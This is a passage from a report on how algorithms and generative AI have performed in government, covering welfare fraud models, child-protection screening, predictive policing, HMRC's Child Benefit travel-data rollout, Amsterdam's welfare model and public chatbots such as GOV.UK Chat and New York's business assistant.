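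The savings are small. DWP's top civil servant, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, put them at less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP did not disclose the model's cost when reporters asked. The model's entry in the government's register of algorithms has details withheld in 17 fields. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the low savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. In July 2026 DWP sent parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

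### Choosing Universal Credit reviews

A model that DWP is testing could increase the burden on claimants. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (November 2026) reported that the model helps to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff re-examine claims already in payment. The department said that staff would make all the decisions.

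Four weeks earlier, parliament had received a narrower answer. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had sent for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the results varied between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures. This can be literally true because DWP describes Targeted Case Reviews as checks on the accuracy of claims at risk of being incorrect. The distinction may matter little to a claimant asked to prove rent, savings and income again.

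Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025) hearing that DWP expected to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on the reviews and save £3 billion to £4 billion. NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports estimated savings of £581 million from them, so the larger figure probably covers a different period or includes future savings.

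Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane, with a history of suicidal thoughts that DWP knew about. A review that ran from August 2024 to July 2025 ended with an order to repay nearly £2,000. Jane attempted suicide because of the distress it caused, and a doctor told DWP about the risk. DWP still opened further reviews, the latest in November 2026, without waiting the six months that are supposed to separate them. An independent examiner upheld two of Jane's complaints, with payments of £250 and £100. DWP apologised and told her to expect no more reviews.

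The case shows that a final human decision helps little when the process leading up to it is itself harmful. The article does not indicate that a model chose the claim, and one case cannot show how common such harm is.

DWP could reduce the harm by first checking claims against data it already holds and by excluding claimants whom a review would endanger. It could also publish the share of reviews that find nothing wrong, with and without the model, which would let outsiders judge whether the model spares more genuine claimants than it burdens.

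### Child protection in Allegheny County

In child protection, a missed case may leave a child in danger, so fewer investigations are not always better. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, the tool uses county records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator. The highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default.

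Workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, the Associated Press reported in 2022. A technical fault, which for a time made the software miscalculate some inputs and display wrong scores, provided a better test of their judgment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones, which the researchers calculated later. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

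This discretion also narrowed a racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of screening decisions and interviews with staff. The disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool alone, but it was 9% with workers making the decisions. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

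That study compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, so it does not show whether families were better off than before 2016. A Stanford evaluation, commissioned by the county and published in 2019, compared the periods before and after the tool was introduced. It found modest gains in accuracy and a smaller racial gap in the share of cases that the county opened for services. Both results could be true, since a score may draw attention to overlooked cases while staff correct some of its errors. The county has kept the tool, which drew further criticism after reports in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining its effect on disabled parents.

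### Predictive policing

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police began a pilot in 2013 and said they aimed to offer help as well as warnings. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for one. The study found that officers had little guidance on how to use the list, and suggested that some had used it to find suspects after a shooting.

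The list was meant to protect people at risk of being killed, but only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on it. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The department stopped using the scores in November 2019. In January 2020, the city's inspector general criticised them as unreliable, partly because they counted arrests that had not led to convictions.

Forecasts of where crime will happen have a similar precision problem. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought software from PredPol, later called Geolitica, that marked small areas where a given type of crime was likely during a shift. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 of its predictions from February to December 2018 with reported crimes and found that fewer than 100 matched, a hit rate below 0.5%.

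Matching against reported crime is imperfect, because some crimes go unreported and a patrol may deter others. The figure also does not show whether the software beat chance, because there is no hit rate for randomly chosen areas to compare it with. The police department told the reporters that it had rarely used the software and had dropped it. Ignoring the advice limited the harm but wasted the money spent on the subscription. The company planned to close at the end of 2023.

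### What experiments on human review have found

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), a classic study of over-reliance, had students monitor instruments in a flight simulator with or without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Reviewers who trust a tool may stop looking for what it misses. The risk is high in benefit offices that send staff only flagged files.

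Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would commit another offence or miss court. Some participants also saw a risk score. Those with the score did better than those without it but worse than the score alone, and they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. The score also led them to raise their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges, which limits how far the result applies to courts.

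An experiment with Dutch civil servants produced a more hopeful result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In two experiments with members of the public (605 and 904 people), participants trusted the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever gave it, which the researchers call selective adherence. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination, though it is not known how long such alertness lasts.

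Involving more professionals does not guarantee less harm. In an experiment the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a risk score when setting bail in roughly 1,900 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate.

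*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the system, and to worsen results where the system alone was better. Allegheny's screeners seem to fit the first pattern, since they knew things about a family that the tool did not, whereas a clerk who sees only the data used to produce a score has little to add.

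### Ben Green's argument and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. Some forbid decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". All assume that people can notice and correct bad advice. Green argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do this, and that the policies therefore cause harm themselves. They let agencies justify adopting flawed tools by citing a protection that does not work, and they shift blame from the officials who bought the tool to the frontline worker who accepted its output.

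Green proposes that agencies justify the use of an algorithm before they adopt it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. People would still take part in decisions, but an agency could no longer cite their presence alone as sufficient oversight.

Allegheny is the best evidence against the general claim, because its screeners did catch faulty scores, but it supports Green's second condition just as much. Researchers could not have established that oversight worked there if the county had not kept both scores and decisions and let outsiders study them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists what reviewers need, including the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information and the right motives. Michigan's unemployment staff lacked the power to change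 outcomes, since they had to apply the same rules as the software.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) raises a different objection, that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. People can also explain a decision, treat a claimant with dignity, take responsibility, or slow a process down, and a reviewer who rarely catches mistakes may still do these things. That is a fair defence of keeping people involved, but an agency relying on it should stop presenting the reviewer as protection against errors. A helpline worker who tells a distressed claimant that the benefit is "free money", as Jane says one did, neither corrects errors nor treats the claimant with dignity.

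DWP already collects much of the evidence that Green asks for. It mixes low-risk requests into its reviewers' work and hides the source of each referral, so it could publish how many flagged requests its staff approve and how many low-risk requests they refuse. It could also have a second team re-examine a sample of refusals without knowing the first decision. That would measure how often reviewers wrongly deny money, which the current fairness assessment cannot do because it treats every refusal as correct.

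## Do successful pilots lead to successful rollouts?

A pilot's results carry over to a rollout only if the rollout keeps the conditions that produced them. The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran a promising pilot, changed the process, and then suspended child benefit for about 14,000 families who were entitled to it. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud model after it did badly in a pilot. England's health service began buying software to read chest scans for more than half of its acute hospital trusts before a trial had shown whether such software led to earlier diagnoses.

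### HMRC's 2024 pilot

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at a cost of £13.3 billion in 2024-25. Recipients generally have to live in the UK. But a parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving it for years.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used passenger details, which airlines submit to the Home Office before departure, to look for parents who had left the country. The Home Office warned that these records could not establish residence on their own, partly because they include people who booked a flight but never boarded it.

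In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office identified 4,262 whose records suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the other 4,183 against payroll tax records and removed 527 who seemed to have a continuing job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

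It found 2,245 of them ineligible, or 61% of the enquiries and 54% of the matches investigated. The second figure is the precision of the travel match. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. It forecast a return of £14 for every £1 spent over five years, compared with the £3 the government usually expects from such work.

The pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible, or 39% of those HMRC contacted. HMRC took the high share of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately.

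### Who approved the changes

HMRC changed the process before the rollout began in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC considered the payroll check too difficult for temporary staff because it requires judgment about things like gaps in pay. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, so a family could lose its payments before anyone looked for evidence of a UK job.

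HMRC also rewrote the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The pilot had shown that staff needed more information about claimants with rights under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement. The new form had 73 questions instead of 14, and HMRC did not test it.

The Home Office's search also covered five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had started. The proportion of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot, so the change did not show in the totals.

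Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed the changes to the payroll check and the form at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official approved them, because HMRC had not put anyone in overall charge of the project or set up a forum to approve major changes. HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks.

The only outside scrutiny came from a cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, that reviews data sharing to combat fraud. The board considers whether the sharing is lawful, proportionate and secure, but departments decide how to use the data. HMRC had to tell the board about variations during the pilot, but neither the board's approval nor the agreement with the Home Office required HMRC to report later changes to its process. HMRC also considered the payroll check an internal matter because staff carried it out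 after the Home Office had shared the data.

HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April, chose the changes in May, asked in June to make the scheme permanent and received final approval in July. The board therefore relied on evidence from a process that HMRC had already decided to alter. The board told the auditors that it expects departments to report major changes, and it now asks them every year whether they have made any.

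The government at first left the staffing problem out of its public explanation. In November 2025 John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, said the department had "streamlined" the scheme (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). A minister gave the same reason two months later in a written answer to parliament (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). The audit reported in June 2026 that staffing had been a key factor.

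### How the rollout went wrong

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and about 22,000 in the next seven. Staff suspended each payment manually, so HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making. But without the payroll check, staff had little information besides the travel record.

Some families had cancelled their trips. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who did not board her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data covered only flights, so families who came home by ferry or train appeared never to have returned. Residents of Northern Ireland often fly back to Dublin and cross the land border. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 Northern Ireland residents and found 744 (90%) eligible.

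Claimants' calls rose sharply from early October, and around the middle of the month HMRC realised that it had to act. Yet it opened the most enquiries in the week beginning 20 October. It stopped opening them at the end of the month, with more than 14,000 matches not yet pursued. It then ran a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored payments to 5,327 families. It also let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents.

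### Why the published rate kept moving

The published share of ineligible claims went from about 4% to about 40% in roughly two months.

| Figures as of | Ineligible | Share | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025, interim | 1,019 | 4.3% | All enquiries, including undecided ones |
| March 2026, revised by HMRC | 9,600 | 40% | All enquiries |
| April 2026, audit | 9,010 | 38% | All matches investigated |
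| 27 July 2026, HMRC | 9,300 | 39% | Closed enquiries |

Most of the rise was due to timing. Eligible parents had a reason to reply quickly, and HMRC closed most of their cases first, then decided most of the ineligible cases in January and February. Marks (2026), in a letter to parliament's Treasury Committee, gave revised figures showing that the ineligible share of closed cases was 8% in December, 27% in January and 41% in February. The interim 4.3% was lower still because it was the ineligible claims found so far as a share of all enquiries, including thousands that HMRC had not yet decided.

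HMRC had also made a recording error. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), its interim figures included people whom it had removed in its initial checks and never investigated. The revision cut the number of eligible families from more than 17,000 to 13,700. That number has since risen as HMRC reversed some of its findings of ineligibility on appeal.

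The early reports therefore overstated how many families HMRC had wrongly suspended and greatly understated how many were ineligible. HMRC's internal forecast instead overstated how many were ineligible. The Detail obtained a document from mid-November 2025 in which officials still expected 64% of cases to prove ineligible.

Even the settled figure of 39% is uncertain. HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, so some of those it counts as ineligible may be eligible parents who missed a letter or gave up. Michigan's unemployment agency similarly treated a failure to reply as evidence against claimants. Telephone confirmation created the opposite risk, since some parents who had left the country may have persuaded HMRC to restore their payments.

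The audit's figures of 54% and 38% both count people whom the payroll check cleared as eligible, whenever the check took place, so removing the early check cannot explain the fall by itself. HMRC attributes the fall to telephone confirmation, which lowered the standard of proof. The longer search probably contributed too, because it could pick up people who had been away years earlier and since returned, but the figures do not separate the two effects. The missing check mainly affected how many eligible families lost money while they waited. About 14,200 families did, ten times as many as in the pilot.

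### Savings and the capped restart

HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. That assumption was based on finding 20,475 ineligible claims, but HMRC found about 9,500. At the pilot's rate of 54%, the 23,794 matches would have produced about 12,800 ineligible claims, so roughly 70% of the shortfall in claims came from opening too few enquiries and the rest from a lower rate than in the pilot.

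The estimate works out at about £6,300 per ineligible claim, which is more than four years of payments for one child. It presumably includes money that HMRC would have paid in later years. HMRC had not yet calculated the extra cost of correcting the process, including handling more than 22,500 calls. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That sum is a poor measure of the distress involved, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything.

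HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in late April.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Restart, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Payroll check | Before any contact | After payments stopped | Before any contact |
| Questions for travellers to Europe | 14 | 73 | 15 |
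| Payments suspended | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| New enquiries | 3,656 in total | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week at first |

In the restart, parents have another month after a suspension to send evidence before HMRC makes its decision. HMRC also excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, and a separate team initially checked how every case was handled.

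By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. Marks described this period of close supervision as a success and moved the scheme to normal operation, with about five in six enquiries still open. In the first rollout, the share of claimants found ineligible rose as the slower cases closed, so the final share will be higher if the same pattern holds. But the early result does not show how many eligible parents will lose payments because they failed to reply.

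### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam designed a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications need investigation. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

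The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, age or nationality, and the city tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city used a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects a score.

The city's fairness standard was that people from different groups should be wrongly investigated at similar rates. DWP's model for advance payments would have failed that standard on nationality.

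Amsterdam ran its first test in May 2022. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. Most agencies don't measure the bias of the process they plan to replace, so they can't tell whether a model would be less biased. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

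The developers then reweighted the training data. They reduced the influence of past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made significant errors, and increased the influence of such cases among people with Western nationalities. After this, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model was better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project. But in March 2022 the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates asked it to stop, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

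The city then tried the model on real applications. The model was still biased, including against women, whereas the first test had found a bias against men. The pilot showed that the model was not fair or effective enough, and the city scrapped it.

The earlier tests were too optimistic, probably in part because the model had learned only from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, whereas in the pilot it had to score everyone who applied. Reweighting can correct a pattern in the old cases without making them representative of new applicants. The pilot still exposed some people to wrongful investigation, but it stopped the city from applying the model to every applicant. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the aim had been to "see if it was going to work". Amsterdam had decided in advance what would count as a good result, and it accepted the pilot's outcome.

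### AI for chest scans in England

Some rollouts move so slowly that the evaluation ends with little to assess. In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's health service, provided £21 million for 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts to buy AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans. The tools can move urgent scans up the queue or mark possible signs of disease, but clinicians must complete their own reading first.

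Trusts in the programme were due to agree contracts by November 2023 and begin using the tools in December, but none did so on time, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by University College London. Three regional networks that the researchers followed closely signed in March, May and September 2024, between four and ten months late. Only 24 trusts (36%) were using the tools by November 2024, and 43 (65%) were by June 2025.

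The delays came mostly from contracting and local setup, and had little to do with how well the software read scans. Losing suppliers challenged decisions, and some threatened the networks' timetables with legal action. Networks could choose a tool but had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts, so some trusts handled their own. Each trust also had its own safety approvals and often its own imaging system, so the same work was repeated across trusts. Dedicated project managers helped where trusts had them.

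The team had planned to study how staff used the tools, but the delays made this impossible (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*). It also had to leave patient outcomes and costs to a later phase.

A separate randomised trial of one use of such software had a result before that phase was complete. The trial, led by the London hospital trust UCLH, covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts (UCLH, 2026). When AI moved abnormal X-rays up the queue, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time from X-ray to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a specialist meeting.

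Three months later, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* announced £20 million to extend the technology to every trust by 2029, calling it "proven". It cited early data showing that radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Those figures compare one step before and after the technology was introduced, whereas the trial measured the whole route to a diagnosis against a control group.

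The trial tested only the reordering of the queue, so it doesn't show that the tools are useless. In 53 cancer cases the AI flagged an X-ray that the radiologist's report had not marked as abnormal, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. A tool that prompts a second look might help such patients. The government would need a trial of that use, with time to diagnosis as the outcome, to justify its claim.

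### Which changes void a pilot's result

A pilot can give a reliable estimate of how one complete process performs on one kind of case. HMRC drew its sample at random and investigated 4,183 matches, so the margin of error on its 54% is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, and chance cannot explain a fall to 38%. But the estimate applied to a process with a search of 12 months, a payroll check by experienced staff, and a short form.

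A change made after the pilot invalidates the pilot's result if it could alter a figure the approval relied on. A new search period or data source changes who is flagged. Replacing experienced staff or removing a check changes how many errors reach the public, and a longer form or an immediate suspension changes how much each error harms the person concerned. Pilots often prompt such changes, as HMRC's did with the form, so an agency that learns from its pilot will rarely roll out exactly what it tested.

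Testing a change does not require repeating the whole pilot. HMRC could have used its own data to estimate the effect of moving the payroll check. The check had cleared 12.6% of the pilot's matches, which implies that about 3,000 families with evidence of a UK job would lose their payments in a rollout of 23,794. The actual number was 5,327, but even the low estimate would have given senior officials a reason to stop and ask questions. HMRC could also have tested the longer form with a few hundred trial letters.

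The pilot might also have revealed the problem in Northern Ireland. If Northern Ireland residents made up the same share of the pilot as of the rollout, they accounted for roughly 125 enquiries, though the payroll check would have removed some. With nine in ten eligible, HMRC could have noticed the problem if it had broken down the results by region. Much rarer faults can go undetected in a pilot of this size.

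A pilot's result can fail to hold at higher volume even when the process stays the same. A telephone team that copes with a few hundred enquiries a week may not cope with 5,000, and mistakes that staff could correct in days then last for weeks. Limiting the number of cases is useful only if officials wait for the outcomes before they lift the limit. HMRC started slowly in August 2025 but sped up after seven weeks, before it knew how most of the early cases would end.

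Ineligible payments continue while a rollout is held back. At 50 enquiries a week, HMRC would have needed about nine years to work through the first rollout's cases. The National Audit Office urged HMRC not to let the experience deter it from trying new methods. A reasonable compromise is to raise the weekly limit in steps, based on the results of each previous step, and to lower it again whenever the process changes.

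HMRC may soon face that choice. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and wants to recover part of the difference by searching a longer period of travel. The Home Office's matches would then include different people, so HMRC could no longer tell from the restart's results how many of them are ineligible. HMRC could run the new search on a random sample and check the matches against payroll records before writing to any of the families.

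## How have generative AI and AI agents performed in government?

Chatbots that answer from published guidance have improved a good deal since 2023, though the best accuracy figures come from the teams that built the chatbots. Staff assistants seem to save office workers some minutes a day. Britain's asylum system and the US veterans' health service let staff use generative AI on individual cases with few checks on what it wrote. Public evidence is scarcest for AI agents.

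Error rates for generative AI go out of date quickly because an agency can replace the model without changing the rest of the system. A mistake from 2023 is therefore poor evidence about a tool launched in 2026. But an agency may also put an older model into wide use, and that model's errors still matter even if newer models are better.

### How a government chatbot finds its answers

Many public chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a fixed set of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team behind the British government's website does this. The team splits web pages into sections and keeps their headings. When someone asks a question, one program blocks inappropriate requests and another separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that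 the guidance can answer. The search looks for sections similar in meaning to the question and favours current, authoritative pages. The model receives the best matches and is told to use only those and to cite them. A final check screens the answer before the user sees it.

If the search misses the right page, even an excellent model lacks the information it needs. The model can also hallucinate, adding something that is not in the retrieved sections. An answer that matches the page will still be wrong if the page is wrong or out of date.

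### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023, built on Microsoft's cloud platform. The NYC Mayor's Office presented it as the first citywide AI chatbot in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that following its advice could break the law. It told users that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

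The city kept the chatbot running. The Markup (2024) quoted Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, as saying "That can't happen to government" about a lawsuit over a wrong answer from an Air Canada chatbot. The city added a notice telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, and appeared to narrow the range of questions the tool would answer. The notice was little help to business owners, because the tool's purpose was to explain the city's rules.

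The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot was still in its test phase after more than two years, and that officials had no plans to end that phase. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Its answers also varied with grammar and capitalization ("NYC" or "nyc"), which is a particular problem for people who speak English as a second language.

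The technology office claimed an accuracy rate above 95%. The auditors calculated accuracy as a share of all the questions users had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August and rated 70 of the answers, 50 negatively. The office reported about 2% negative feedback, counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors reported 71%, but this covers only the 3% of answers that users rated, and annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating.

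Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had removed it by 4 February. Its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. At the rate of use in summer 2025, it would have answered about 31,000 questions over its life, at roughly $19 each before running costs. This is a rough estimate, because use may have been heavier at other times. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) lists city agencies that still use generative chatbots, including Emergency Management.

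### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype of its GOV.UK chatbot in July 2023, using the same technology as ChatGPT. Government Digital Service (2024) reported problems with accuracy and reliability, and the team kept the chatbot in testing. GDS later switched to Anthropic's Claude models. Government Digital Service (2026) announced the chatbot's launch in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, nearly three years after the prototype. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that week.

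Government Digital Service (GDS) first tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. The web version received 23,838 questions from 10,136 people, and the app version received 2,670 from 641 people in four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits the increase to both the work of its data scientists and better underlying models.

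An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. GDS says inaccurate answers often covered only part of a question. It does not report how many were incomplete and how many were false, although a missing detail and a wrong visa deadline can have very different consequences. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate one and 12% got none.

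GDS did its own measuring, using subject experts and automated tools, including one that uses a second language model to grade the answers. The AI Security Institute, another government body, helped attack the system in safety tests. Users in the two pilots made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate answers, and GDS reports that all failed. The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the tool useful, but only 45 people seem to have replied, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

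New York and GDS started within months of each other but differed most clearly in testing. GDS scored each change against six criteria and dropped changes that did not help. New York's auditors received a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too brief for them to judge what the city had checked. The GDS accounts give no cost to compare with New York's.

### Alaska's probate assistant and America.gov

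The Alaska Court System built a chatbot, the *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, to guide people through probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. Thomson Reuters reports that the court worked with LawDroid, a legal technology company, and used a grant from the National Center for State Courts. In *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, Perlo (2026) reported for NBC News that the court had planned a three-month project but was more than 15 months into it, a schedule overrun of at least 400%. In one test, AVA referred a user to a law school in Alaska, although the state has none.

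According to Perlo's article, also held in the AI Incident Database, the team wrote 91 probate questions to test the assistant but cut the list to 16 because a person had to review every answer, which took too long. An assistant that answered all 16 correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 3% for a perfect score on 91. Running 20 questions cost about 11 cents, so nearly all the expense of testing was people's time.

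The court released the assistant in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The delay probably hurt few people, because the assistant draws on probate material that the court already publishes.

The US government's chatbot, America.gov, changed within two days of its launch on 29 September 2026, so any tests run on the first day would have needed repeating. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot first contradicted the president's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions.

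The White House promised that the America.gov chatbot would draw its answers only from official sources. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 health questions. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, she notes that its answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Checking the answers against those sources would miss any errors in the sources themselves.

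### Microsoft Copilot in British departments

From October to December 2024, the British government trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. Staff estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, but the trial could not show what they did with the time.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 of its own Copilot licences over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. When the department observed people doing set tasks, those using Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails a little faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and their Excel data analysis was slower and less accurate.

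DWP compared Copilot users with staff who had no licence and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this a better estimate than the 26-minute figure, though it still relies on self-reported survey data. Microsoft says AI could cut more than 70% of the half hour civil servants spend on email each day. That would save at least 21 minutes on email alone, more than DWP found across all the routine tasks it studied.

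These trials all used versions of Copilot from 2024 and early 2025, so the Excel result in particular may no longer hold. Departments deciding on licences now would need to repeat the observed tasks with current versions.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office tested two AI tools on asylum cases in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other searches official information about claimants' home countries. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, and that the search tool saved 37 minutes a case. Reviewers found decisions of similar quality with and without the tools. The evidence is limited because staff logged their own times and the offices were chosen for their availability.

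Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the time savings and the finding on decision quality come from checked summaries. The 23-minute saving doesn't appear to account for the specialists' time.

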